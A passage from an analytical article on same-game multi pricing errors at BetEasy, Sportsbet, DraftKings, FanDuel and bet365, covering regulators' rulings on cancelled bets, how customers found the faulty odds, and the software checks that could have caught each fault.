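It also describes the misread bets as highly unlikely, when they were impossible. The engine may have quoted them because it estimated how closely the two legs were linked without recognising that both depended on the same final margin. That would explain why the odds get longer as the gap between the two required margins widens. In its *Intro* to a similar product, Sportradar describes multiplying the legs' probabilities together and then by a correlation factor taken from simulations. For an impossible pair, the factor should be exactly zero. If it is estimated at 0.003 and each leg has a 50% chance, the fair odds are 1,333, which looks like an ordinary long shot. SportCast may have used another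 method, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### How customers found the fault

Whelan estimates a 19% margin for combinations. At that margin, correct odds of 5.07 mean a 16% chance of winning. A bet with that chance at odds of 1,506.02 returns about A$241 on average for every A$1 staked.

The five complainants placed 62 of the affected bets. BetEasy's other customers placed 3,440 same-game multis on the NBA, and only 26 included an affected leg. One customer placed 17 of those 26, so six people accounted for 79 of the 88 affected bets. BetEasy used these figures to argue that the complainants knew about the fault. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who had won large sums at the wrong odds were the most likely to complain. But the figures do show that ordinary customers hardly ever chose these legs, which is probably why the fault went unnoticed for so long.

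The first complainant included an affected leg in 36 of his 40 bets. The second, whom BetEasy linked to him by IP address, opened her account on 8 December and put a first-quarter line in each of her first three bets.

The evidence was clearest for the other three complainants, who placed 23 same-game multis between them, the only ones they had ever placed with BetEasy. Every one backed the outsider both to win the first quarter and to cover the first-quarter line. A team that wins the quarter also covers a line of +3.5, so the second leg made the bet no harder to win, yet it raised the odds from about 8 to more than 750. It is hard to see why they would have added that leg 23 times unless they had noticed its effect on the odds.

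### Almost five hours from noticing to stopping

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December | BetEasy releases the update |
| 7 December | First complainant bets A$25 at 1,506.02 |
| 8 December, 11:11 | BetEasy notices an apparent pricing error and starts investigating |
| 11:15 | Second complainant opens an account, and later bets A$20 at 1,506.02 |
| 13:14 and 13:15 | Third and fourth complainants bet A$250 and A$80 at 757.58 |
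| 13:57 | Fifth complainant bets A$40 at 506.07 |
| 16:01 | BetEasy takes the affected markets down |
| 18:25 to 18:28 | BetEasy emails three complainants to cancel their bets |

The fault ran for between 35 and 59 hours, depending on the hour of the release, before BetEasy noticed it, and for another 4 hours and 50 minutes afterwards. Four of the five complainants placed their winning bets after BetEasy had noticed the fault, and those bets account for about A$300,000 of the A$340,000. Closing the markets at 11:11 would have prevented those bets.

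BetEasy investigated before it closed the markets. At these prices it should have closed them first, even on a faint suspicion of an error. The earlier comparison between suspending a market and keeping it open applies here too. A wrong price loses the bookmaker about A$240 per A$1 staked, while a correct one earns it 19 cents. If customers stake the same amount whether or not the price is wrong, closing is the better choice once the chance of an error exceeds 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,260.

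If BetEasy didn't know at 11:11 which legs were at fault, as may have been the case, it would have had to close every same-game multi on the NBA, but that would still have been cheap. If the 3,440 ordinary bets were spread evenly over the weekend, about 320 fell in those 4 hours and 50 minutes. Assuming A$50 a bet, BetEasy would have lost roughly A$3,000 in profit. Even if Sunday was three times as busy, the cost would have been under A$10,000.

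The Commission does not record who noticed the error, what alerted them, or whether they had the power to suspend a market. The delay could have come from uncertainty about the fault, waiting for approval, or trouble isolating the affected markets. Letting any trader suspend a market first and explain later would address the first two causes. Addressing the third requires a switch that turns off all same-game multis on a sport at once.

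Settlement didn't catch the problem either, and the engine credited the winnings at the wrong odds. The first complainant had A$37,650.50 in his account and had asked to withdraw A$35,000 before BetEasy cancelled the withdrawal and took the money back.

### The argument over who should pay

BetEasy cancelled 98 bets under its obvious error rule and refunded the stakes. Of the 88 that the fault had affected, 71 had lost and 17 had won. The other ten turned out to be unaffected, so BetEasy paid the four winners among them and let the six losers keep their refunds.

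The customers with winning bets did not get the correct odds either. The Commission gives the stakes for six of the complainants' seven winning bets. Those six would have paid about A$3,456 in total at the correct odds, but the customers got back only their stakes, which totaled A$430.

BetEasy argued that the error was obvious. It submitted 35 prices for comparable bets from its own books and other bookmakers', ranging from 4.22 to 12.27. The prices were for matches played in February 2020, more than two months after the disputed bets, but the Commission still found them useful.

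A lawyer for three of the complainants replied that customers could not have recognised the error. He argued that BetEasy had never explained how it calculated these odds, and that if bookmakers need an outside supplier to price such bets, an ordinary customer can hardly be expected to check them. Two of his clients had received odds of 757.58 and the third 506.07 for the same bet. He also produced five same-game multis from April 2019, at odds between 1,563.97 and 3,573.98, which BetEasy had not cancelled. The Commission answered that prices move as a match approaches, and that the April bets involved rare feats by individual players. Both answers are reasonable, although the odds were wrong both before and after they dropped to 506.07.

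The lawyer also cited an earlier ruling in which the Commission had judged each leg's price separately and ignored the combined odds. The Commission distinguished that case because the legs there came from different matches and their odds were multiplied together. A same-game multi has a single price for the whole combination, so that was the price to examine. The Commission declined to consider whether the error rule was unfair under consumer law, saying that question was outside its jurisdiction.

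In February 2022 the Commission ruled for BetEasy. It found that cancelling the bets was "not unreasonable" and that a customer with a reasonable knowledge of betting and basketball would have seen the error. That test comes up again in the bet365 case of 2025.

The complainants' best argument was their lawyer's charge that BetEasy's internal auditing had failed to detect the malfunction, which showed a lack of judgement and vigilance. In the same decision, the Commission restated its principle that error rules should not protect bookmakers from a "lack of vigilance". Yet in its reasons it did not answer the charge or weigh the hours between 11:11 and 16:01. In BetEasy's defence, the error came from a software bug rather than a misjudged price, and it affected a type of bet that few people placed. That may excuse the first two days, but not leaving the markets open after staff had noticed.

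Making BetEasy pay for every bet struck after 11:11 would have been an odd remedy, because the money would have gone to customers who very probably knew the odds were wrong. A penalty for the delay would have avoided that. The ruling let BetEasy cancel a bet placed at 13:14 as freely as one placed the day before, which gave bookmakers little reason to stop taking bets sooner.

### Checks that work without knowing the right price

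A person could see that something was wrong with 757.58 without knowing that the correct figure was 8.40. Software testers handle such cases with metamorphic testing. They run a program on two or more related inputs and check a relation that must hold between the outputs. If the relation fails, the program has a fault, even if nobody knows the correct outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method, mainly for its use on language models.

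For same-game multis, let A be a combination of legs, and let B be another leg that is certain to win whenever A wins. Then "A and B" is the same event as A, so

P(A and B) = P(A).

Adding B must therefore leave the odds unchanged, apart from small differences due to rounding and margin. A tester could price "Memphis to win the first quarter" with "Utah −7.5", add "Memphis +3.5 in the first quarter", and price the bet again. After BetEasy's update, the odds would have jumped by a factor of about 90.

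The test takes little computation. A team that wins a period also covers every positive line for that period. Basketball has four quarters, two halves and the full match, so with two teams there are 14 pairs of win and line bets to check per match. BetEasy could have run the test before the release and every few minutes afterwards.

The test would miss a bug that also changed the period for the "first-quarter winner" leg. Both Memphis legs would then apply to the full match, and adding the line would again make no difference. Checking for impossible combinations covers that gap. An engine should refuse "Memphis +2.5" with "Utah −11.5" when both apply to the full match. This check has to run on the request sent to the supplier, because the bet on the customer's screen was possible and became contradictory only when BetEasy's code translated it.

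Some suppliers do check requests in this way. Sportradar's *Common Responses and Errors* lists error messages for contradictory selections, selections that imply one another, combinations with a negligible probability, and requests that lack a required setting. The last check could stop a fault like BetEasy's if a forgotten match period arrives as a missing value. If the bookmaker's code fills in a zero, and zero means the whole match, the request looks complete. Protobuf's *Proto Best Practices*, a guide to a common format for messages between programs, recommends reserving zero for "unspecified".

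Bookmakers face commercial pressure to relax these checks. Sportradar lets them combine legs that imply one another if they submit their own odds for each leg, and presents this as a way to increase betting and reduce rejections. This is harmless as long as the extra leg doesn't change the price, so a bookmaker that allows such bets has even more reason to test that the price stays the same.

The limit mentioned earlier, that a combination can't be more likely than its least likely leg, catches odds that are too short. When Rana and colleagues requested 33 combinations of basketball and tennis bets on Kalshi, 13 of the quotes broke that limit. It would not have helped BetEasy, whose odds were far too long. The chance that two legs both win also has a minimum, which is the sum of their separate chances minus one. But for two legs at about 50% each, that minimum is zero, so it doesn't rule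 out any price.

A limit on the odds would have reduced the damage without detecting the fault. With a limit of 100, the A$250 bet would have paid A$25,000 instead of A$189,395. But the same limit would also have shortened the odds on genuine long shots, such as those five bets from April 2019.

### Other updates that changed the wrong prices

The dispute behind the ruling that the lawyer cited also began with an update. According to the Northern Territory Racing Commission's *Reasons for Decision Sportsbet AFL 40 Disposal Gambling Disputes* (2019), the bookmaker Sportsbet adjusted its model for Australian football in May 2019, raising individual players' estimated chances of recording 40 disposals (kicks and handballs) by 1–2%. Sportsbet tested the markets on individual players, which were fine. But the model also priced a market on whether any player in the match would reach 40, and the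 odds on "No" rose sharply, in one match from 1.50 to 1.80 and then 2.25.

The next day, Sportsbet temporarily withdrew the adjustment because of an unrelated problem, but only the individual markets returned to their old prices. A trader happened to see the wrong odds about two days after the original change. Sportsbet told the Commission that it offered about 2,000 markets and did not specifically monitor this one.

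Comparing all prices before and after the release, including those nobody meant to change, would have exposed the fault. If each player's chance rose by 2% of its previous value, "No" at 1.30 should have moved to about 1.31, but in two matches it moved to 1.67. Across all nine matches, the wrong odds were 18% to 50% above the original ones. The Commission decided that these errors were not obvious, because five of the prices Sportsbet had meant to offer were also above its historical range and one of the wrong prices was within it. Sportsbet therefore owed its customers the full winnings, whereas BetEasy's far larger error was easier to cancel.

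In April 2022 Sportsbet overwrote values in its code while fine-tuning the software. According to the Northern Territory Racing Commission's *Decision Notice and Reasons for Decision* (2023), it offered odds of 301 to 1,401 on same-game multis that should have been between 4.25 and 8.75. One customer placed 106 of these bets and, by Sportsbet's calculation, would have made a profit whichever team won and whichever quarter had the highest score. This suggests another check, which is to add up the implied probabilities of every combination of winning team and highest-scoring quarter. Leaving out ties, there are eight combinations, and the total should be roughly 100% or more. At odds of 301 or longer, it is less than 3%.

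Sportsbet had another fault in September 2023, in its model for women's Australian football, though there is no indication that an update caused it. The Northern Territory Racing and Wagering Commission's *Decision Notice and Reasons for Decision* (2026) describes two players who were each priced at 1.25 to score a goal. The engine offered 131 on both of them scoring, when the correct odds were 1.48. Calculating the minimum chance of both events happening, which was no help in the BetEasy case, exposes the error here. Even if each player had only a 75% chance of scoring, both would score at least 50% of the time, so the fair odds can't be longer than 2.00.

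Sportsbet cancelled all 44 affected bets on the day it found that fault, five days before the match. Its customers could bet again at the correct odds, whereas BetEasy had already credited its complainants' winnings.

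## DraftKings in 2023, wrong odds from a supplier for 13 minutes

On 24 October 2023, about three hours before the first game of the NBA season, DraftKings published first-quarter totals for individual players as if they covered the whole game. Customers could bet on LeBron James of the Los Angeles Lakers to score more than 8.5 points against the Denver Nuggets, while other bookmakers had set his total at 23.5. The incorrect totals came from SportCast, which had also supplied BetEasy. DraftKings displayed them from about 16:22 to 16:35 Eastern time. In Massachusetts alone, customers staked $4,182 on them and stood to collect more than $575,000.

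### How one quarter became a whole game

Odds can pass through several companies before a customer sees them. The Maryland Lottery and Gaming Control Commission's *SimpleBet, Inc. and DraftKings, Inc. Commission Report* (2024) describes one such chain. SimpleBet, a supplier that had agreed to merge with DraftKings, calculates odds from other companies' data and sends those odds to bookmakers, which use them to adjust their own. At every step, the sender and receiver have to agree on what each number refers to.

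This case involved over/under markets, in which customers bet on whether a player's total will be above or below a given figure. Bookmakers usually choose the figure so that both results are about equally likely. For James, 8.5 points was a sensible figure for one quarter.

Before the error, DraftKings had told SportCast that it could not yet handle first-quarter player markets, but SportCast sent them anyway. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Jacob List, DraftKings' senior director of regulatory operations, blamed a miscommunication. He said DraftKings' software was set up to translate full-game player markets, so it displayed the first-quarter ones as full-game markets. The error affected every player on both teams, but only in same-game multis.

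DraftKings' software dropped the match period from the odds it received, whereas BetEasy's code had dropped it from the requests it sent to SportCast. DraftKings had relied on its supplier not to send data that its software would misread. The software would have been safer if it had discarded any player market for a period it did not support.

In response, DraftKings told SportCast again that it would not offer these markets and asked SportCast to review its internal communications. Commissioner Eileen O'Brien asked whether repeating a request that had already failed was enough. List replied that DraftKings was also moving its same-game multis to its own software. The move removes one source of misunderstanding between companies, but a bookmaker's pricing software and website still have to use the same period.

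### Customers needed three minutes

News of the odds spread quickly. Matt McAfee, an Indianapolis bettor who produces content for a popular online betting group, heard about them at about 16:25, three minutes after they appeared (Purdum, 2024, *A 13-minute error and the erosion of the bettor-bookie relationship*). Word also spread on Reddit, according to Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings Sportsbook Can Void Contested NBA Bets In Massachusetts*.

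DraftKings withdrew the odds far faster than BetEasy had. It is not publicly known who or what alerted DraftKings. Massachusetts customers were placing about 14 bets a minute, which added roughly $44,000 a minute to what DraftKings might owe in that state. Even if a trader had noticed the error at once and spent five minutes confirming it, the potential liability there would have grown by about $220,000. When customers bet this quickly, a bookmaker gains more from checking odds before it publishes them than from reacting a little sooner.

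### Why a stake limit does not cap liability

The Massachusetts figures show how little money customers needed.

| | Total | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | 178, from 138 customers | |
| Stakes | $4,182.36 | $23.50 |
| Possible payout | $575,436.82 | $3,233 |

The largest single bet was $500. A stake limit restricts only the stake, but the bookmaker's liability also grows with the odds. The payout was about 138 times the money staked, close to the 128 times that a seven-leg bet would return at odds of 2.00 per leg.

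Combining legs also multiplies the pricing error. Suppose the engine offers odds of 2.00 on legs that each have a 90% chance of winning and, for simplicity, are independent.

| Legs | Odds offered | Chance that all win | Liability on a $10 bet | Average payout on a $10 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 90% | $20 | $18 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 73% | $80 | $58 |
| 5 | 32.00 | 59% | $320 | $189 |
| 7 | 128.00 | 48% | $1,280 | $612 |

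In McAfee's case, a stake limit failed as well as the odds. He told Purdum that DraftKings had cut his limits after he profited from an earlier controversy in January 2022, and that he had since been unable to stake more than about $10 on a same-game multi. This time he tried $100 on seven legs at 1,500–1, and to his surprise DraftKings accepted it. The reason is unknown, though the mislabelled markets may have fallen outside the rule that restricted him. All seven legs won, for $150,000. Under his usual limit, he would still have won about $15,000.

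In December 2025, Massachusetts approved the first American rules requiring bookmakers to notify customers whose stakes they limit and explain why, according to The Deep Dive's *DraftKings Loses $934,000 Dispute Over Baseball Betting Error*. These notices would not explain why a limit had failed to apply.

Capping the payout on each bet would have helped only with the most extreme bets. With a $5,000 cap, 178 bets could still cost $890,000, more than DraftKings risked in Massachusetts. DraftKings needed a limit on its combined liability from all multis on the game. If that limit had been $50,000 for the state and bets had arrived at a steady rate, the engine would have stopped after about 15 bets, or just over a minute.

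Such a limit is harder to calculate because ordinary multis often contradict one another. A bet on James to score more than 23.5 points and a bet on him to score fewer can't both win, so adding up every possible payout overstates the risk. A better method is to simulate the game many times, as Watts did, and add up the payouts in each simulation. Some customers win and others lose on an ordinary night, but on 24 October most of the bets on the wrong totals would have won in most simulations, which should itself have triggered an alarm.

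### Ten errors a day, and whether one could ruin the company

List defended DraftKings' record at a second hearing, on 30 November. According to draft minutes in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Revised Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), he cited 50,000 to 100,000 markets a day and an error rate below 0.01%. At 100,000 markets, 0.01% would be ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year, so DraftKings should expect wrong odds on its site on most days even though the rate per market is low.

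The rate also depends on how DraftKings counts errors. One mistake on 24 October affected many markets at once. If it changed three totals for each of 16 players, it produced 48 wrong markets, or nearly five days' worth at List's upper figure. The count also includes only errors that somebody found, and a slightly wrong price in a quiet market counts the same as the error that put James at 8.5.

List warned that there would be more errors and that one of them "might financially cripple our company". McAfee replied to Purdum, "No it wouldn't. We know how much they're making."

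McAfee is right about an error of this size. Totals have been disclosed only for Connecticut ($151,000) and Massachusetts (about $575,000). If the average of those two held in all 20 jurisdictions involved, DraftKings' liability would have been about $7m. WCPO's *Ohio sportsbooks voided $77 million in bets over 13 months* reports that customers in Ohio staked $8.5bn with the state's bookmakers over those 13 months. At a 10% margin, those bookmakers together would have kept about $2m a day.

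But List was talking about a future error, and a longer one could cost far more. If the odds had stayed up for the 4 hours and 50 minutes that BetEasy needed, and customers had kept betting at the same rate, the $7m would have grown to about $160m. He also argued that the loss may have little to do with the size of the control failure, because the same typo could cost $150 or $150 billion. That is true only if the bookmaker has no working limit on its total liability, so the danger of ruin is a better argument for setting such a limit than for letting bookmakers cancel bets afterwards.

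### How the states divided

| Jurisdiction | Decision | Bets affected |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | DraftKings had to pay | 215 winning bets, amount undisclosed |
| Connecticut | DraftKings had to pay | 81 bets, $151,000 |
| Massachusetts | DraftKings could cancel, but had to pay customers three times their stakes | 178 bets, about $575,000 |
| 17 others, including Indiana | DraftKings could cancel | Undisclosed |

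Purdum counts 18 states that allowed cancellation, which matches this table if his figure includes Massachusetts.

Many states leave these decisions largely to bookmakers. WCPO found that Ohio did not investigate the October bets, although four customers there had asked it to, claiming a total of $36,095. One of them, Garrett Price, said he had found the odds in the app himself and never heard back from the regulator.

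The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Cancelled or Voided Wagers* requires a bookmaker to ask the commission for permission before cancelling bets because of a pricing error. The bookmaker must explain why cancelling would serve the state's interests or protect the integrity of the industry. The commissioners then weigh factors such as fairness to customers and public policy. O'Brien noticed that DraftKings had left the explanation out of its original request.

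Nobody seriously disputed that 8.5 was the wrong total for James. List said customers had discussed the error on social media and combined several almost certain outcomes into one bet. The commissioners disagreed mainly over DraftKings' responsibility. SportCast had made a similar mistake in January 2023, and New York had let DraftKings cancel those bets. O'Brien argued that the October dispute would never have arisen if DraftKings had been refused permission the first time. Commissioner Bradford Hill also objected to a second cancellation for what he considered the same error. Commissioner Jordan Maynard disagreed with them, saying he could not stomach enriching people who had taken advantage of the system.

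Maynard still doubted that DraftKings would have asked to cancel the bets if James had scored fewer than eight points. List said the company had decided before the game began to make the request, and a spokesperson told Purdum that it refunds losing bets too. But McAfee's email arrived at 19:59, about 25 minutes into the game, when DraftKings had already had three hours to warn customers. The Massachusetts rule prevents a bookmaker from cancelling before the regulator decides, but it does not forbid a warning. An email before the game would have shown that DraftKings was not waiting to see whether the bets won.

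DraftKings had already compensated the 14 of the 138 Massachusetts customers whose multis had the wrong totals in fewer than half their legs. It treated a higher share as a sign that the customer was exploiting the error. This is a reasonable clue but weak proof, since a customer who just liked several of the totals would also have a high share. Commissioner Nakisha Skinner proposed giving all 138 the same compensation, Maynard asked for it in cash, and the commissioners voted three to two to approve the cancellation on those terms.

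Three times the stakes is $12,547, although WCPO reports the cost as $15,546. Either way, DraftKings avoided about 97% of the possible payout, so the decision gave it little financial reason to improve its checks. The customers who had staked the most also received the most under the formula, and they were probably the most certain that the odds were wrong. An equal payment to each customer, with a separate fine for the repeated fault, would have avoided that problem.

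In a 2020 statement quoted in Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Sportsbook Pins NJ Sports Betting Palp On Tech Vendor*, New Jersey's regulator said that not cancelling bets automatically encourages bookmakers to maintain proper controls. Fortune's *Bet365 ordered to pay $519,000 to customers who won sports bets* (2024) reports that the regulator made bet365 repay 199 customers after the company changed the odds on their winning bets without asking the regulator first. Vixio's *New Jersey Orders Bet365 To Reimburse Patrons $519,000* (2024) adds that an audit had uncovered the changes. However, not cancelling bets automatically can reward customers who search for faults.

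Massachusetts later took a position closer to New Jersey's. In 2025 a DraftKings trader wrongly marked the baseball player Nathan Lukes as not playing, which let a customer combine closely related bets on his hits at inflated odds. The Massachusetts commissioners unanimously refused to cancel the 27 bets, worth $934,000. The Straight's *DraftKings forced to pay out $934,000 after costly trader error* quotes Skinner, who had proposed the 2023 compromise, as calling it "the cost of doing business". The states still disagreed. The Deep Dive reports that Pennsylvania let DraftKings cancel the related selections, while New Jersey ordered full payment. This time DraftKings' own staff made the mistake, so doing the work in-house had not removed the need for checks.

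### FanDuel's five-goal start

FanDuel, another large American bookmaker, had blamed a supplier for wrong odds three years earlier. In July 2020 it gave FC Cincinnati a five-goal start against Atlanta United at odds of about 1.75, so a bet on Cincinnati would win even if the team lost by four. FanDuel said that a supplier had installed a new type of bet incorrectly, and matches in other leagues had the same problem.

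The odds looked ordinary, probably because the mistake was in the handicap. Suppose Atlanta was expected to score 2.0 goals and Cincinnati 0.8. The Poisson model described earlier gives the bet a 97% chance of winning, and each $1 staked returns about $1.71 on average. A check that flagged only unusually long odds would have missed the mistake.

Human review also missed wrong odds at FanDuel. Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Sportsbook Palp Leads To NJ, IN Investigations* describes a customer at The Meadowlands in New Jersey who staked $5,360 after the teller got a supervisor's approval, then accepted an offer to bet another $4,640. The supervisor may have considered only the size of the bet. An industry source said the line was up for about a day, contradicting another account of 15 minutes, yet it drew only about a dozen bets.

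New Jersey made FanDuel pay all 11 of its affected customers, but FanDuel did not disclose the total. Legal Sports Report cites an ESPN figure of more than $100,000 for bets on the wrong line, but it is unclear whether that includes bets worth about $60,000 that FanDuel cancelled in Indiana.

Stake limits work much better against this kind of error. At odds of 1.75, customers must stake about $57,000 before the bookmaker owes $100,000, compared with $727 at the average odds of the DraftKings bets in Massachusetts.

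### Checking odds before customers see them

Bruce Band, who headed sports betting at the Massachusetts regulator, told the November hearing that bookmakers should check odds from outside suppliers. The simplest check is that each price arrives labeled with the match, player, statistic and period it refers to. The bookmaker's software should reject any price with a missing or unsupported label. This would have stopped the DraftKings error as long as SportCast's messages stated the period, but it can't detect a label that is present but wrong. In November 2025 the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Order No. 2888* addressed DraftKings' failure to prevent certain bets, including bets on a market that named the wrong participant.

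Comparing a player's total with his scoring average can reveal wrong labels of that kind. James's career average was 27.2 points a game, so 8.5 was 31% of it, while the correct 23.5 was 86%. His opponent Michael Porter Jr. had a total of 5.5 and an average of 17.5, which is also 31%. An engine could hold back any total below half a player's average until a trader had checked it. This would sometimes delay a correct total, for example when a player returning from injury will play only a few minutes. An injury lowers only that player's total, so the engine can check whether the other players' totals are also low, as they would be if the period were wrong.

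A bookmaker can also compare its odds with those of its rivals, although this check is weaker when several bookmakers share a supplier and unavailable to whoever publishes first. DraftKings' rules defined an error as odds "materially different from those available in the general market", so the company was already prepared to make this comparison when it wanted to cancel bets. Making it before publication would have shown 8.5 against 23.5.

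DraftKings could also have compared the wrong totals in its same-game multis with the correct ones in its ordinary markets on the same game. If it priced "over 8.5" and "over 23.5" at about 50% each, the two prices implied that James had almost no chance of scoring between 9 and 23 points. Software can find that contradiction without outside data. With three hours to go before the game, DraftKings would have lost few bets by holding the multis back for a trader to check, since most customers could have placed their bets later.

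## bet365 in 2025, a pricing fault unnoticed for 20 days

On 28 March 2025 bet365, a British bookmaker licensed in the Northern Territory, began offering a rugby league same-game multi at roughly ten times the correct odds. Its staff noticed on 17 April, and bet365 then took back A$32,452 it had already credited to three winning customers. All three complained to the regulator now called the Northern Territory Wagering Commission (the successor of the Northern Territory Racing Commission), which rejected their complaints on 7 August 2026.

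The three had placed the same bet on Manly Sea Eagles v St George Illawarra Dragons, a National Rugby League (NRL) match on 17 April. To win, they needed the scores to be level after ten minutes and neither team to score a try, the sport's main way of scoring, in the first 7 minutes 30 seconds. Nobody scored until the 18th minute, so both parts of the bet won.

| Stake | Odds offered | First payout | Payout at revised odds of 3.00 | Taken back |
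|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$32 | 34.00 | A$1,088 | A$96 | A$992 |
| A$1,000 | 34.00 | A$34,000 | A$3,000 | A$31,000 |
| A$20 | 26.00 | A$520 | A$60 | A$460 |

The Straight's *Same-game faulty* (2026) puts the total at just over A$31,400, apparently because it subtracts the stakes from the original payouts but not from the revised ones.

bet365 blamed a tool that priced "time of first try" markets. Both legs had correct odds when sold separately, 2.50 for level scores and 2.05 for no early try. The odds went wrong only when a customer combined them.

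### The most that two related legs should pay

If the two legs had nothing to do with each other, the odds on both would be 2.50 × 2.05 = 5.125. But a match without an early try is more likely to be level at ten minutes. For any two legs,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

When A makes B likelier, P(B given A) is greater than P(B), so the combination is likelier than the product of the separate chances. Its fair odds must therefore be shorter than the product of the legs' fair odds. The combination's odds on the website should likewise be shorter than the product of the legs' website odds, 5.125, as long as the bookmaker takes at least as much margin on the combination as on the two legs together. A combination also can't be likelier than its least likely leg, so the odds should be no shorter than about 2.50. The correct price was therefore somewhere between about 2.50 and 5.125, and both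 26.00 and 34.00 were too long.

By a rough calculation, bet365's revised price of 3.00 looks reasonable. If the score is level at ten minutes, the bet loses only if both teams have scored equally and one of them did so with an early try. This is rare, because a match that is level at ten minutes is usually 0–0. In an earlier dispute, BetEasy told the Commission that the first try came within eight minutes in about half of 136 matches in 2019. The calculation assumes that tries arrive at a steady rate matching that figure, as goals do in the Poisson model, that the teams are equally strong, and that three in four conversion kicks succeed. The chance of an early try followed by a level score at ten minutes is then about 5%. Subtracting that from the 40% implied by odds of 2.50 leaves 35%, or odds of about 2.9.

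If the true chance was one in three, each A$1 staked at 34.00 returned A$11.33 on average, so bet365's average loss was A$10.33. At 26.00, its average loss was A$7.67.

The same calculation suggests a possible cause. A 5% chance corresponds to odds of 20.00, and the real chance is probably lower because the conversion and restart after one try leave less time for another. Odds of 26.00 or 34.00 would therefore be plausible for level scores *with* an early try, so the tool may have swapped "no try before 7:30" for its opposite when it passed the leg on. The Commission doesn't describe the fault in enough detail to test this guess.

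The ceiling is easy to check because it requires only the odds of each leg and the direction of the relationship between them. An exact price takes more data. Watts, for instance, required at least 20 earlier games for each basketball player. The ceiling would also have caught Sportsbet's error of September 2023, when the engine offered odds of 131 on a combination of two players at 1.25 each. The combined odds should have been at most 1.56.

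However, the check would miss an engine that multiplies the odds of related legs, because the result equals the ceiling. Sportsbet made that mistake in July 2018. It let a customer combine bets on the winner of the NRL grand final and the man of the match in the same game, and its software multiplied the odds. Sportsbet warned against such bets in its rules, using the example of a team at 3.00 to finish in the top four and 26.00 to win the competition. Multiplying gives 78.00, which is too high because a team good enough to win the competition is very likely to finish in the top four. According to the Northern Territory Racing Commission, Sportsbet cancelled the customer's 16 bets on 31 August, about five weeks after he placed them.

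### Why a smaller error lasted longer

bet365's odds were 9 to 11 times too high, and the error lasted 20 days. BetEasy's staff noticed within about two and a half days when its odds were up to 297 times too high. Many checks that catch very large errors have thresholds too high to catch smaller ones.

Odds of 34.00 are ordinary for a multi, so capping odds at 100 would not have blocked them. At 34.00, it takes a stake of about A$294 to trigger an alarm on payouts above A$10,000, compared with about A$6.64 at BetEasy's odds of 1,506.02. Few customers stake hundreds of dollars on whether a match is level after ten minutes.

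The Commission had no directly comparable prices from other bookmakers to check bet365's against. Even where such prices exist, they can be only a rough guide. Among Kalshi markets of similar size, Rana and colleagues found an average gap between buying and selling prices of 11.89 cents for combinations and 5.12 cents for single events.

There are also too many combinations for people to watch. Thirty yes-or-no events give 435 pairs. By the formula in *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing combinations, they give more than a billion possible groups of legs. Sportsbet told the Commission in 2019 that it did not monitor multis in the same way as single markets because combining markets was so complex.

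### What a review of large payouts can find

bet365 found the fault through a manual review of large returns. The A$34,000 payout came on the same day and probably prompted it, although the Commission doesn't identify the bets that bet365's staff examined. If so, the discovery depended on one customer staking A$1,000. The other two bets paid A$1,088 and A$520, which a review of large payouts could easily have passed over.

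In this kind of review, the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what sort of fault to look for, only to ask whether a winning bet should have paid so much. But the review comes after the match and depends on somebody having bet heavily and won. It also finds only errors that cost the bookmaker money. If the tool had offered 1.50 instead of 3.00, customers would have lost out and no large payout would have drawn attention to the error.

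If bookmakers reviewed potential payouts when customers placed their bets, they wouldn't need to wait for a win to notice a pricing fault. A bet of A$1,000 at 34.00 creates a potential payout of A$34,000 as soon as the engine accepts it. Sportsbet seems to have had such a trigger in 2018, since its traders reviewed the grand final bets when they "hit the intercept", a phrase the Commission doesn't explain. But that review came only after five weeks.

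A sudden jump in one customer's stakes can also be a clue to a pricing fault. In April 2019 BetEasy listed the choices for "time of last try" under "time of first try", so customers could bet on the first try being scored within 75 minutes, which had happened in every match that season. The quoted odds of 2.18 were too ordinary to look like an error. One man staked A$3,562 on four multis that included such bets. The largest of the four stakes was A$2,016, although he had never staked more than A$300 on any of his more than 4,500 earlier bets.

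Counting wins would detect a pricing error even if nobody placed a large bet. At odds of 34.00, a combination should win in fewer than 3% of matches, so if it wins in three or more of ten, something is probably wrong. This test would raise an alarm 70% of the time if the fault gave those odds to a combination with a true chance of one in three, and 0.26% of the time if the true chance were 1 in 34. The NRL plays about eight matches a week, so ten matches would have been played within two weeks. The test doesn't require any bets, because software can compare old results with the odds the engine would have offered.

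A bookmaker that ran the test on 10,000 correctly priced combinations at these odds would get about 26 false alarms. That is too many for automatic suspension, but traders could easily check them all, starting with any that exceed the ceiling.

### Eleven days between discovery and repair

bet365 asked for a technical fix on 17 April and deployed it on 28 April. The Commission says that bet365 addressed the error promptly, but not whether customers could still combine the two legs during those 11 days. The rest of that weekend's NRL round and probably the whole of the next fell within them.

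Blocking one combination should take minutes, although repairing a pricing tool can reasonably take 11 days. Both legs had correct odds on their own, so bet365 could have kept selling them separately and lost very little business. At the 19% margin that Whelan estimates for combinations, blocking this one was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above about 1.8%, and bet365 knew by the evening of 17 April that there was an error.

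The total cost is also hard to judge because the Commission doesn't give the number of affected bets, the amount bet365 paid on earlier winners, or the size of payout that triggers a review. It doesn't explain why the fault began on 28 March either. There is no evidence of a software update, though that would be an obvious possible cause.

### Whether a reasonable bettor would have noticed

bet365's terms allow it to settle bets at a revised price if it identifies an obvious error before, during or after the event. They also let it take back money credited by mistake. In March 2026 the Commission had already upheld bet365's right to reverse a credit of A$53,585.20 to another customer.

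The Commission therefore had to decide whether the error was obvious. Under its objective test, an error is obvious if the odds would have looked wrong to "a reasonable person exercising ordinary wagering judgement" at the time of the bet. One complainant argued that he had no reason to suspect an error, and compared the odds to an unusually generous price on a well-regarded racehorse. The Commission accepted that he had bet in good faith, but ruled that his own belief did not matter.

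bet365's best evidence was the odds on the two legs. A customer who multiplied them would have got about 5, and 34.00 is more than six times that. Some of its other evidence was weak. bet365 pointed out that there was no try before 7:30 in nine of the two teams' eleven previous matches that season, or 82%. If that were the true chance, fair odds for that leg would be 1.22, and the supposedly correct 2.05 would itself be a large error.

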